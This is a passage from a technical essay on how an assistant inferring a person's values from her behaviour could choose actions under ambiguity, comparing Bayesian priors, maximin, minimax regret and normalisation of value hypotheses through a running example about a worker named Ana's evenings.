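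If Ana makes Boltzmann errors and the assistant has seen her in every situation, the centroid is

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

For a person who values variety, the centroid is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the same reward function that only restates what the person does. If the person chose extra work on 90% of evenings, shorter hours on 9% and free evenings on 1%, the scores would be 0, −2.3 and −4.5, after shifting them so that the highest is 0. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that other researchers had already found this reward function can go wrong in new environments, but they defend it on the grounds that it minimises average error when nothing further is known.

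Lazzati and Metelli prove that, without added constraints, planning with the centroid in any new environment amounts to copying the expert's most frequent action in each situation. The proof assumes that the observer has seen the expert in every situation, and that the expert either never errs or follows the Boltzmann rule. If a driver always turned left at a junction to reach the sea, and the council then swapped the two roads, the assistant would still turn left. This is disappointing for a method meant to carry values into new environments, though it's hard to see what else a designer who knew nothing more could justify.

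The simulations show the same tendency. In one, an expert on a ten-by-ten grid moved right for a few steps and stopped. The new grid reversed the controls, so the action for "right" moved the agent left. The centroid policy mostly replayed the expert's actions, much like a comparison policy that matched the expert's frequencies of situations and actions as closely as possible. When the agent started outside the area the expert had visited, the comparison policy headed for the squares the expert had used most, while centroid policies for experts who sometimes err went to any square the expert had used. A reward function drawn at random from the feasible set produced behaviour that bore little relation to the expert's.

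The simulations used small, fully predictable grids and compared patterns of behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli did not score the policies against a true reward function, so the simulations don't show whether averaging would have left the expert better off. The method also works only where a program can list every situation, but there it needs little data. If an expert who never errs visits 20 situations, each with at least a 10% chance of appearing in any one recorded run, their bound guarantees the exact centroid with 95% confidence after 60 sufficiently long runs, and the remaining uncertainty is about the prior.

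### The case for using probabilities

One argument for the criterion is coherence, since an assistant that violates it can choose an option that another plan beats under every hypothesis. Suppose shorter hours were worth 2.8 to Ana under both hypotheses instead of 3. No value of $p$ would then make them the best arrangement. A lottery that gives her extra work with probability 2/7 and free evenings with probability 5/7 has an expected score of $20/7 \approx 2.86$ whether she likes the work or works from habit, so it beats shorter hours in both cases. More generally, for any finite list of options and hypotheses, if no set of probabilities makes an option best, some lottery over the others has a higher expected score under every hypothesis.

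However, coherence does not determine which prior a designer should use. A designer with $p = 0.1$ and one with $p = 0.9$ are equally coherent, even though one of them is serving Ana badly.

Probabilities also let a designer use what people know about one another. A rule without probabilities must either exclude the implausible mirror-image Ana or treat her as seriously as the other two. A designer can instead give her a probability of 0.001. Her largest possible regret is 10, so she then adds at most 0.01 to the expected regret of any arrangement, and she can change the decision only when the best arrangements are otherwise nearly tied.

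### False precision and rare values

A designer who chooses $p = 0.28$ may have no reason to prefer it to 0.24 or 0.31, yet each number leads to a different arrangement. Christensen and colleagues repeat a common criticism, which they trace to Manski among others, that a Bayesian decision is justified only if someone can supply a credible prior.

The town survey shows how a prior can create confidence that the data don't support. The replies left the share of residents in favour of the road between 48% and 68%. If every possible share among the silent fifth is equally likely, there is a 90% probability that the true figure lies between 49% and 67%. But if 98% of the silent residents favour the road, the true figure is 67.6%, and the interval will miss it in every survey, however large. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes Moon and Schorfheide's general result that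 such Bayesian intervals end up inside the feasible set. This makes them too narrow by the standard that an interval should usually contain the truth, whatever the truth is.

An analyst can avoid this by using probabilities only for what can be learned from the data. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) shows how to estimate the feasible set without putting a prior on the parameter inside it, for researchers who find such a prior hard to specify or contrary to the spirit of partial identification. This method describes the uncertainty honestly but does not produce a decision. Christensen and colleagues reach decisions by averaging over what can be learned from the data and guarding against the worst case for the rest.

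A Bayesian can also reply that the decision often doesn't require a precise value of $p$. If the designer's knowledge places $p$ between 0.4 and 0.8, extra work is best throughout that range. If the range is 0.2 to 0.35, any of the three arrangements could be best, and the designer should admit that the choice depends on the prior. Refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the problem entirely, since an assistant that always arranges extra work acts just as it would if $p$ were at least 0.3, although acting this way is not evidence that $p$ is that high.

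The other objection concerns people with rare values. Suppose 1,000 people work late every evening, 200 because they like it and 800 from habit, and the assistant can't tell them apart. With an accurate prior of $p = 0.2$, it gives everyone free evenings. The total regret is 2,000 an evening, compared with 2,200 for shorter hours and 3,200 for extra work. All of this regret falls on the 200 people who like working late. Random errors would affect different people each evening, but these affect the same 200 because the prior never changes.

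A defender can answer that someone who didn't yet know which group she belonged to would choose this rule because it gives her the lowest expected regret. But the 200 do know which group they belong to, or could find out, and the assistant's accurate prior is no consolation to them. Choosing people at random would help them only a little. If the assistant gave extra work to a randomly chosen fifth of the 1,000 each evening, those who like the work would still lose 8 on average, those who work from habit would lose 0.8, and the total would rise to 2,240. Expected regret can't measure whether that would be a fairer way to share the loss.

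## Protecting against the worst case

A designer who can't defend any particular probability that Ana likes her work can leave probabilities out and compare the arrangements by their worst cases. The result depends on whether "worst" means the lowest score or the largest regret.

Maximin chooses the action whose worst outcome across the feasible set is best. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, the mathematician Abraham Wald adapted it from John von Neumann's theory of games by treating uncertainty as an opponent, Nature, who always plays against the decision-maker. Extra work is worth 0 to Ana if she works from habit, and free evenings are worth 0 if she likes the work. Shorter hours are worth 3 in both cases, so maximin selects them.

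Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 4 for extra work, 10 for free evenings and 7 for shorter hours, so this rule selects extra work. If $u_h(a)$ is the score of action $a$ under hypothesis $h$, the two rules are

$$\text{maximin: } \max_a \min_h u_h(a), \qquad \text{minimax regret: } \min_a \max_h \Big[\max_{a'} u_h(a') - u_h(a)\Big].$$

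Both rules are meant to be cautious, but they lead to different choices for Ana. Maximin guarantees her a mediocre evening, while minimax regret limits how much better off she could have been with a different choice. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests reading the largest regret as the most a decision-maker might have to pay in compensation for a wrong choice. On that reading, an assistant that arranges extra work would never owe Ana more than 4 an evening.

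If the assistant may choose at random, it can reduce its worst-case expected regret below 4. Suppose it arranges extra work with probability $q$ and shorter hours otherwise. Ana's expected regret is $7(1-q)$ if she likes the work and $4q + (1-q) = 1 + 3q$ if she works from habit. The first falls as $q$ rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Both are 2.8 at $q = 0.6$.

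No other mixture does better. To see why, suppose Ana likes the work with probability 0.3. The expected regret is then 2.8 for extra work, 2.8 for shorter hours and 3 for free evenings. Every mixture of the three therefore has an expected regret of at least 2.8, so its regret must be at least 2.8 under at least one of the hypotheses. Randomising doesn't help with maximin, because no mixture guarantees Ana an expected score above 3.

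### When every arrangement is bad

Suppose that if Ana works from habit, she is also miserable for reasons the assistant can't change, which lowers all three scores in that column by 20. Extra work now scores −20, free evenings −16 and shorter hours −17. Maximin switches from shorter hours to free evenings, because −16 is the best of the three worst outcomes. But the assistant's choice makes as much difference to Ana as before, so the regrets haven't changed and minimax regret still selects extra work.

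Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, make this argument about central banks. A bank has to choose a path of interest rates when its data fit several accounts of how the economy would respond. Under each account, the loss includes a constant that the bank's choice can't change, which reflects future shocks and where the economy is already heading. A bank that minimises its worst-case loss therefore gives most attention to "states of distress in which every action performs poorly". Regret subtracts the lowest loss achievable in each state, which removes the constant and leaves only the part of the loss that the bank can affect.

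The argument is even stronger for value learning. Adding the same number to all of Ana's scores doesn't change what she chooses, so her behaviour could never show whether the 20 should be there. Maximin would make her evenings depend on that number anyway. Minimax regret doesn't require it, although both columns must still use the same unit.

### Robust reward learning

Lazzati and Metelli turn worst-case protection into a general method in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (January 2025), published some months before their work on reward centroids.

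The method treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward function. If a driver's route is the best one by her own values, no other route can score higher under the true reward function. If her route is merely within 2 points of the best, more reward functions satisfy the constraint. Feedback can also come from judging other people's behaviour. If a woman watches two strangers drive and says who drives better, she reveals something about her own values, not theirs. The reward functions that satisfy every constraint form the feasible set.

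The intended use becomes a loss function $L(r, x)$, which gives the loss from output $x$ if $r$ is the true reward function. For planning, $x$ is a policy and the loss is its regret. If the task is to estimate how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, $x$ is a number and the loss is its distance from the right answer. The robust choice minimises the largest loss over the feasible set $F$, and the loss that remains is

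$$I = \min_{x} \max_{r \in F} L(r, x).$$

Lazzati and Metelli call $I$ the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. For Ana's evenings, $I$ is 4 if the assistant must pick one arrangement and 2.8 if it may randomise. For backing up her files, it is 0. If $I$ exceeds the loss a designer is prepared to accept, she needs different feedback or a stronger assumption. But Lazzati and Metelli point out that a stronger assumption lowers the measured loss and may add an error that the designer can't measure. For example, assuming that Ana does what is best for her brings $I$ down to 0 even if she works from habit.

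This measure improves on Skalse and colleagues' test for harmless ambiguity, which gives only a yes or a no. Suppose one hypothesis scores three actions 1, 0 and 0, and another scores them 0.9, 1 and 0. The ambiguity fails the test because the best actions differ, but taking the first action never leads to a regret above 0.1. The best mixture takes the first action ten times in eleven and the second otherwise, which lowers the largest expected regret to about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly write that an equal mixture of the first two actions would also be better than always taking the first, but its expected regret is 0.5 under the first hypothesis.

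No single simple algorithm can find the robust choice for every kind of feedback and every use. Lazzati and Metelli provide an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how much better one policy is than another by a person's own values. It searches the feasible set for the smallest possible difference, $m$, and the largest, $M$, and returns the midpoint, $(M+m)/2$, so the error can't exceed $(M-m)/2$. Both searches are convex problems, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Rob-ReL solves them by alternately adjusting the reward function and the penalties for violating the constraints.

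Rob-ReL has only finite data, so it has to estimate how the policies behave. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, its error is at most $I + \varepsilon$ and its estimate of $I$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. The proof assumes that some reward function satisfies every constraint by some margin. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the required number of recorded runs grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so four times as many runs are enough to halve $\varepsilon$, though extra runs don't reduce $I$.

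In a small example, a simulated driver called Alice values balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Rob-ReL estimated how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. It had six pieces of feedback: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of single trips. Any difference from −0.62 to 1.02 was consistent with this feedback, so its estimate was 0.2, with a largest possible error of 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. A program that picked an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. But the range includes zero, so Rob-ReL couldn't establish that Alice prefers always steering right.

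### A compromise that describes nobody

A designer who doesn't yet know how an assistant will use what it learns may want it to store a reward function for later. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the most robust reward function to store can lie outside the feasible set, meaning the data have already ruled it out.

In one example, a person values three objects, and the feasible set consists of the value lists (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) and all their weighted averages. Each object might be worth anything from −1 to 1, so the guess that minimizes the largest possible error on any object is (0, 0, 0), which is never off by more than 1. But this guess must be false, because the three values add up to at least 1 in every feasible list.

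The same can happen with Ana. Suppose the only two hypotheses are that she likes the work and that she is her own mirror image, with scores of 0, 10 and 7 for the three arrangements. Extra work and free evenings each have a largest regret of 10, and shorter hours have a largest regret of 7. To minimise the largest regret, an assistant that maximises a stored reward function needs one that ranks shorter hours first, although neither hypothesis does. The function's purpose is to limit her losses rather than to describe her, and a compromise can limit them even if it matches no one's values.

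The method also needs a limit on how large rewards can be, which is another assumption that Ana's behaviour can't justify. Her pitches to her client were consistent with a yes and a no having arbitrarily large opposite values. Once the client accepts 51% of the pitches instead of half, pitching and not pitching both have unlimited worst-case regret, and the rule can't choose between them. Lazzati and Metelli construct a similar case in their paper on reward centroids to show why worst-case methods have to bound the feasible set.

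### Treatment choice

Economists study a closely related problem called treatment choice under partial identification. An authority must decide who should receive a treatment, such as job training, when its data don't show whether the treatment helps.

Suppose the data show only that a training scheme changes welfare by somewhere between −2 and 6 per person. Maximin trains nobody, because leaving people alone guarantees that the scheme does no harm. If the authority trains a share $a$ of applicants, its regret per applicant is $6(1-a)$ if the effect is 6 and $2a$ if the effect is −2. These are equal at $a = 0.75$, where both are 1.5, so minimax regret trains three applicants in four. Manski's general formula for an effect between $L < 0$ and $U > 0$ is

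$$a = \frac{U}{U - L}.$$

If Ana's assistant could choose only between extra work and free evenings, the formula would give it a 10/(10 + 4) = 5/7 chance of arranging extra work.

In practice, the authority also has to estimate the bounds from a sample. Jörg Stoye solved a version of this problem for a single experiment with imperfect validity, and Yata's *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2023) extended the solution to many measurements at once. Yata's rule is exact if the errors follow a normal distribution of known size. It makes a definite choice between two policies when the range of possible effects is small compared with the sampling noise, and randomises when the range is large. Noisy data already make the decision vary from sample to sample, so less deliberate randomisation is needed.

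Yata applied the method to a programme that built schools in 132 villages in Burkina Faso, chosen by a score. The question was whether to build in the top fifth of the villages that had just missed out. The data provide little evidence about villages below the cut-off, so Yata assumed a limit on how quickly enrolment could change with the score. For a plausible range of limits, the minimax-regret choice was not to build, because the benefit didn't justify the cost.

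A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Admissibility is the weakest of the usual criteria, but it excludes many foolish rules when the effect is point identified. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that, with two policies and normal errors, every rule is admissible under partial identification, including one that adopts the policy whenever the third decimal of the estimate is a 7.

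To see why, suppose a rival rule is never worse than this one. A range of data distributions could arise whether the policy helps or harms. Under each of them, the rival must adopt the policy at least as often as this one does, in case it helps, and no more often, in case it harms. The two rules must therefore adopt it equally often, on average, under each distribution. With normal errors, this is possible only if they make the same decisions.

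Maximin narrows the choice by ignoring the evidence. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, keeping the existing policy is maximin-optimal regardless of the data. Suppose Ana's assistant could choose only between extra work, worth 10 if she loves her job and 0 if she works from habit, and shorter hours, worth 3 either way. If she works from habit, any rule that sometimes arranges extra work gives her less than 3 on average. Maximin would therefore keep her on shorter hours even if strong but imperfect evidence suggested that she loved her job.

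Minimax regret does use the data, but it may not give a unique answer. When the range of possible effects is wide enough, infinitely many rules share the smallest worst-case regret, and they can lead to different decisions. In one example, the estimate from the most similar country has a standard error of 3.9, and the effect at home could differ from the effect there by up to 18.75. If that estimate is 19, Yata's rule adopts the policy with probability 0.91, while another minimax-regret rule always adopts it. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the second rule, which randomises least often within a broad class of rules, because authorities may not want to leave policy to chance.

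### Averaging over what the data can settle

Christensen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about how often people choose each option, which more data would eventually reveal. The second is about what more data would not reveal, such as why people choose an option. Their hybrid rule averages over the first kind and guards against the worst case for the second.

To apply the rule, the analyst first finds each action's largest regret across the feasible set for each possible value of the quantities that data can reveal. The analyst then averages these regrets, giving more weight to values that fit the sample well, and chooses the action with the lowest average. Christensen and colleagues prove that this can do better than the common shortcut of treating the best estimate as exact.

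Suppose two studies each estimate an upper limit of 3 on the harm a training scheme could do, and the scheme's benefit is at most 2.5. Someone who takes the estimates as exact will reject the scheme, since adopting it risks a regret of 3 and rejecting it risks only 2.5. But suppose each study's true limit is equally likely to be 1 or 5, independently of the other. The lower limit applies, and it is 1 with probability 3/4 and 5 with probability 1/4. The average largest regret from adopting the scheme is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2, which is less than 2.5, so the hybrid rule adopts it. Christensen and colleagues also applied their rule to 14 randomised trials of job training to decide whether to offer a programme to young people in Germany, and for some groups its recommendation differed from the shortcut's.

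The hybrid rule needs no prior on the part that data can't update, so it avoids the main objection to Bayesian decisions under partial identification. It is also much easier to compute than a fully minimax rule. But it helps little in Ana's case, because her assistant has watched her work late every evening for a year and has almost no uncertainty left to average over. If the assistant has to pick one arrangement, the hybrid rule reduces to minimax regret and selects extra work.

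### Implausible worst cases

Worst-case rules can give an absurd hypothesis as much influence as a sensible one. If the designer adds mirror-image Ana to the original two hypotheses, the largest regret from extra work rises from 4 to 10, while the largest regret from shorter hours stays at 7, so minimax regret then selects shorter hours.

This objection is serious and arises in practice. Opocher notes that the worst cases in proofs are often degenerate and sometimes implausible, and suggests recalculating the worst case once the data have ruled out some possibilities. That would help with many economic problems, but not with Ana's case, because no amount of her behaviour can rule out her mirror image.

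Some excessive caution comes from poor calculation rather than from the worst-case criterion itself. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, criticise an earlier robust method for using a loose worst-case bound, which made its policies too conservative, and calculate the exact worst case instead. A robust method can also recommend doing more than a standard one. In their study of Head Start, an American programme for young children from poor families, a standard method that assumed there were no hidden differences between families enrolled no children. The robust method gave priority to children whose families had low incomes and whose mothers had little education.

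Ignoring probabilities can also be an advantage. A program in training may learn a proxy goal, which produces the right behaviour in nearly every training situation and the wrong behaviour in a few. If those few make up one situation in 10,000, training for the best average result hardly penalises the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training programs to minimise their worst-case expected regret instead, so that a rare situation counts as much as a common one. It proves that ideal training of this kind, unlike ideal training for the average, is robust to the problem. In experiments, current minimax-regret methods still sometimes produced a wrong goal, but less often than training for the average.

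A designer who finds maximin too pessimistic could use a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) discusses this rule, which gives weight $\alpha$ to each action's best outcome and $1 - \alpha$ to its worst. Extra work then scores $10\alpha$, free evenings $4\alpha$ and shorter hours 3, so extra work wins when $\alpha$ is above 0.3. The rule is less pessimistic than maximin, but the designer now has to defend a value of $\alpha$ instead of $p$.

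Minimax solutions can also be hard to compute. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that finding one is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Sometimes it is hard even to tell whether a solution exists. But with a finite number of arrangements and hypotheses, the best mixture is the solution to a linear program, a type of problem that ordinary software solves quickly even with thousands of entries. The difficulty arises when the options are policies for a complicated world and the feasible set has no simple shape.

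### Leaving Ana's evenings to chance

The best mixture for Ana has a largest expected regret of 2.8, but if she likes the work, she has a 40% chance of getting shorter hours, which would give her a regret of 7. If the assistant had arranged extra work without randomising, her regret could not have exceeded 4. Randomising therefore lowers her largest expected regret but raises the largest regret she could actually have. Opocher makes a related point about research, that a minimax-regret guarantee applies to the method of producing a recommendation, not to the recommendation someone receives.

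For small, repeated decisions, the assistant can alternate between options on a fixed schedule instead of choosing at random. It could arrange extra work on three evenings a week and shorter hours on the other two. If the scores add up across evenings, her average regret is 2.8 under both hypotheses. She might also find a fixed timetable easier to live with than a random choice each night.

An assistant can't divide a decision such as whether to accept a job in another city. It would have to make a single random draw, and Ana would live with the result. She could reasonably complain that the lottery ignored everything about her, even if its odds were optimal. For decisions like this, a designer could rule out randomising and accept the higher figure of 4. The assistant could also use the regrets to choose which question to ask her first.

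### What an unchosen option can change

Suppose Ana's employer starts offering a sabbatical, worth 0 to her if she likes the work and 12 if she works from habit. The best score under the habit hypothesis rises from 4 to 12, so the regret of every other arrangement under that hypothesis rises by 8.

| Arrangement | Regret if Ana likes the work | Regret if Ana works from habit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
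| Extra work | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Free evenings | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Shorter hours | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Sabbatical | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Once the sabbatical is an option, minimax regret selects shorter hours instead of extra work, even though the values of those two options haven't changed. An employer who wanted Ana to work less could therefore get that result by offering a sabbatical that the assistant will turn down. If the assistant may randomise, it chooses at random between extra work and the sabbatical and never selects shorter hours.

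The regrets rise, a defender can say, because the sabbatical is a real opportunity, and failing to arrange it is a real loss if Ana works from habit. That doesn't explain why an assistant that rejects the sabbatical should change its choice between the other two options. The problem grows as the assistant gets better at finding options, because each one it finds and rejects may reverse its earlier choice. Maximin doesn't have this problem. The sabbatical's worst outcome is 0, so shorter hours remain the best choice.

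Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied such trade-offs systematically, and the work appeared as a book chapter in 1954. The mathematician John Milnor listed conditions that a reasonable rule for choosing without probabilities might satisfy. Some are hard to dispute: the rule should rank all the options, it shouldn't depend on the order in which someone lists them, and it should prefer an option that is better under every hypothesis. The rules differ on four others:

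| Condition | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option doesn't reorder the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding a constant to every score under one hypothesis changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Listing a hypothesis twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An even mixture of two equally good options is no worse than either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

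Ana's case illustrates the first three failures. Adding the sabbatical as an option reverses the choice under minimax regret, and subtracting 20 from every score in the habit column reverses it under maximin. Under equal probabilities, counting the habit hypothesis four times makes the assistant choose free evenings. Hurwicz's rule fails the last condition when, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and two options score (10, 0) and (0, 10). The rule rates each option at 8 but an even mixture of them at 5, because the mixture is worth 5 under both hypotheses.

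No rule can satisfy all the conditions. If two options score (6, 0) and (0, 6), swapping the names of the hypotheses turns each option into the other, so a rule that ignores names must rank them equally. Adding 4 to both scores under the first hypothesis gives (10, 0) and (4, 6), which both average 5. If added constants change nothing, these options must also tie, and if other options don't matter, they must tie on any menu. The same reasoning makes any two options with equal averages tie, so the rule must treat the hypotheses as equally probable. Listing one hypothesis twice then changes the averages, which breaks the third condition.

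Maximin's failure is the hardest to accept for an assistant that learns from behaviour, because it makes the decision depend on a constant that behaviour can't reveal. Minimax regret's failure is easier to contain, because a designer can fix the list of arrangements in advance and leave off any that the assistant couldn't make. The condition about names is also questionable, since it treats "likes the work" and "works from habit" as interchangeable labels. A designer who has good evidence that four in five people similar to Ana work from habit has no reason to accept that condition, and using any of the four rules would mean ignoring the evidence.

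## Comparing the size of errors under different values

Under minimax regret, Ana got extra work because 4 is less than 7. But the 4 comes from the values of a woman who works from habit, and the 7 from the values of a woman who likes the work. Nothing Ana has done shows that a unit of regret is the same size under both sets of values.

At most, her preferences could fix the relative sizes of the gaps between scores within each column. If she works from habit, a score of 3 for shorter hours on a scale from 0 to 4 means that she would be equally happy with a 75% chance of free evenings and a 25% chance of extra work. If she likes the work, a score of 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 means that she would be equally happy with a 30% chance of extra work and a 70% chance of free evenings. Multiplying a column by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change these odds, so the column still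 predicts the same choices.

Her mistakes don't determine the unit either. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person makes fewer mistakes when she has more at stake, but her choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and her scores. Multiplying the scores by 5 and dividing $\beta$ by 5 leaves the predicted mistakes unchanged.

The central bank that Kitagawa and Martinalli study is unsure how the economy will respond to interest rates. It can still measure its losses under different accounts of the economy on one scale, because it knows its targets and how much weight it gives to inflation and output. Ana's assistant, however, is unsure about the values it would need to set such a scale.

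Rescaling or shifting the habit scores can therefore change the assistant's choice without changing any prediction about Ana:

| Habit scores | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value, even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | Shorter hours | Extra work | Extra work |
| Multiplied by 5 | Shorter hours | Shorter hours | Free evenings |
| Increased by 5 | Extra work | Extra work | Extra work |
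| Both hypotheses rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Shorter hours | Shorter hours | Shorter hours |

Multiplying by 5 turns the habit scores into 0, 20 and 15. The regret from extra work rises to 20, while the largest regret from shorter hours is still 7. For expected value, multiplying the habit scores by 5 has the same effect as multiplying the odds of habit by 5. So a designer who has estimated how many people work from habit also needs to decide how large a unit of the habit scores is relative to a unit of the other scores.

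Adding 5 changes the scores to 5, 9 and 8. The worst score for extra work is now 5, which is higher than the 3 for shorter hours. Extra work is still the choice under the other two criteria.

In the last row, the scores are 1, 0 and 0.3 if Ana likes the work and 0, 1 and 0.75 if she works from habit. Shorter hours then have an average of 0.525 and a largest regret of 0.7, while the alternatives each have an average of 0.5 and a largest regret of 1. The three criteria agree because of the rescaling, so their agreement is not reassuring.

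### Giving each hypothesis an equal say

Philosophers have the same difficulty with moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral theory is true. Someone torn between two theories may want to weigh how wrong an act is under each, but each theory has its own arbitrary unit. A normalisation is a convention for putting them on one scale. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) and *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) evaluate normalisations by whether they give theories an "equal say", meaning that equally probable theories have equal influence on the decision.

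Ted Lockhart proposed treating the range, the gap between the best and worst options, as the same for every theory. He compared this to an election, where votes count equally however strongly the voters feel. Andrew Sepielli objected that other gaps have as good a claim, such as the one between the average option and the best. Amartya Sen had already raised a similar objection to the matching rule for comparing people's utilities, and the alternative Sen mentioned amounts to equalising the gap between the worst option and the average. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour equal variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Here is what each convention does to Ana's habit scores if her scores for liking the work stay at 10, 0 and 3:

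| What the normalisation makes equal | Habit scores multiplied by | Choice with an even prior | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to average | 1.86 | Extra work | Shorter hours |
| Variance | 2.47 | Shorter hours | Shorter hours |
| Range | 2.5 | Shorter hours | Shorter hours |
| Average to best | 3.4 | Free evenings | Shorter hours |

With an even prior, each of the three arrangements wins under some convention that sounds neutral.

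There is reason to prefer range and variance to the two conventions that measure from the average. Suppose one theory rates most options about equally and a few as terrible, and another is its mirror image, with a few wonderful options. The theories should presumably have equal influence, and they do under range and variance, but the other two conventions favour one theory over the other.

Equalising ranges works badly when a theory sorts everything into two categories. In an example from both works, Sophie has a murderer at her door and could save her family by lying. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion happy lives down to ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. Equalising the ranges makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. So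 Sophie mustn't lie, even if her confidence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. Equalising variances gives absolutism less influence because it places so many options at the extremes.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments for variance. The first measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest flat theory, one that scores every option the same and so never affects a decision. With ordinary straight-line distance and a fixed number of options, this is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The second measures how much decisions improve, as scored by a theory, when that theory is given slightly more probability. Under some assumptions about the possible decisions and theories, only equal variance makes this improvement the same for every theory.

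Each argument depends on a choice that could have been made differently. If distance means the largest gap on any single option, the argument from distance supports equalising the range. If only the chance of changing a decision matters, and not the size of the improvement, the argument from probability supports equalising the average difference between pairs of options. One of their collaborators wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled way to normalise each utility function separately had "in a certain sense" failed. That seems fair, since the arguments rule out some methods but leave more than one.

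### When the stakes really differ

Equalising either the ranges or the variances of two hypotheses is misleading when they share a part. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian who counts only humans with one who also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. A world of 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 to the first and 500 to the second. The natural reading is that both give a human the same value. Equalising the ranges cuts the value of a human to a fifth for the second utilitarian, and equalising the variances has a similar effect. Suppose one hypothesis is that Ana cares about her pay, and another is that she cares about her pay just as much and also about seeing friends. Either normalisation would usually imply that Ana cares less about her pay if she also cares about seeing friends.

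These methods don't allow one hypothesis to have more at stake than another. A hypothesis that Ana barely prefers extra work, with scores of 0.1, 0 and 0.03, gets the same influence as a hypothesis that she scores it 10. MacAskill and colleagues therefore reject such methods as accounts of how theories really compare, and recommend variance only when there is no fact about how the theories compare.

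Even as a fallback, variance depends on how someone lists the options. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of two theories that score four options 18, 16, 6 and 0, and 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a variance of 54. Splitting the last option into two with no morally relevant difference raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. The second theory then loses influence relative to the first, only because its highest-scoring option is listed as two. They propose giving each option a size, which the two versions would divide between them. But then a designer has to decide how much of the space of possible evenings "shorter hours" takes up.

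It also matters whether the spread covers only the options at hand or every option the person might face. MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both works, which appeared in the same year, but the works reach different answers. *Moral Uncertainty* tentatively comes down on the side of the options at hand, since nobody knows the spread over everything. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the wider set, partly because the narrow version can go round in circles. Suppose Ana has three possible motives, and there are three arrangements, A, B and C:

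| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| C, B, A | 0.4 |
| A, C, B | 0.3 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 |

When only two arrangements are available, a narrow normalisation gives every motive the same gap between them, so the arrangement favoured by the more probable group of motives wins. Motives with a combined probability of 0.7 favour B over A, 0.7 favour C over B, and 0.6 favour A over C. An assistant that faced these choices in turn could rearrange Ana's evenings three times and return to the original arrangement.

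### Bounds on the feasible set

A designer can't avoid choosing a scale by letting the feasible set contain every scale, because all three options would then have unlimited maximum regret and minimax regret couldn't be used to choose between them. If habit scores of 0, 4 and 3 fit Ana's behaviour, so do 0, 4 million and 3 million. Multiplying a reward function by $c$ multiplies every regret by $c$, so any regret above 0 can grow without limit. Extra work has unlimited regret if she works from habit, free evenings have unlimited regret if she likes the work, and shorter hours have unlimited regret in both cases.

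Worst-case methods need a bound on rewards, such as −1 to 1, but Lazzati and Metelli note that it isn't clear what bias this introduces. The robust method they proposed earlier keeps every reward between 0 and 1.

For a one-off choice like Ana's, the bias is easy to work out, because the worst case always uses the largest multiple that the bound allows. The shape of the bound therefore determines how the hypotheses compare. If the assistant allows every rescaling between 0 and 1, the worst case stretches each hypothesis until its best and worst scores reach those limits. This is range normalisation, and it leads the assistant to arrange shorter hours, as in the last row of the first table. If the designer instead limited each reward function's straight-line distance from a flat one, the worst case would stretch each hypothesis to the same standard deviation, which is variance normalisation.

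When one bound on reward covers many situations, a rare event can also make ordinary ones count for very little. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, Ana values an unlikely promotion at 1,000 and her best evening at 10, and nothing scores below 0. If no reward may exceed 1, her best evening can score at most 0.01. Under a hypothesis without the promotion, an evening could score 1. The assistant would therefore give almost no weight to what Ana wants from her evenings under the first hypothesis, because under that hypothesis she values the promotion much more.

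### Whether the comparisons mean anything

A sceptic can say that the search for a scale is pointless because a value hypothesis is only a ranking of options and lotteries. On this view, the ranking has no unit, so we can't say whether one Ana's 4 is smaller than another's 7.

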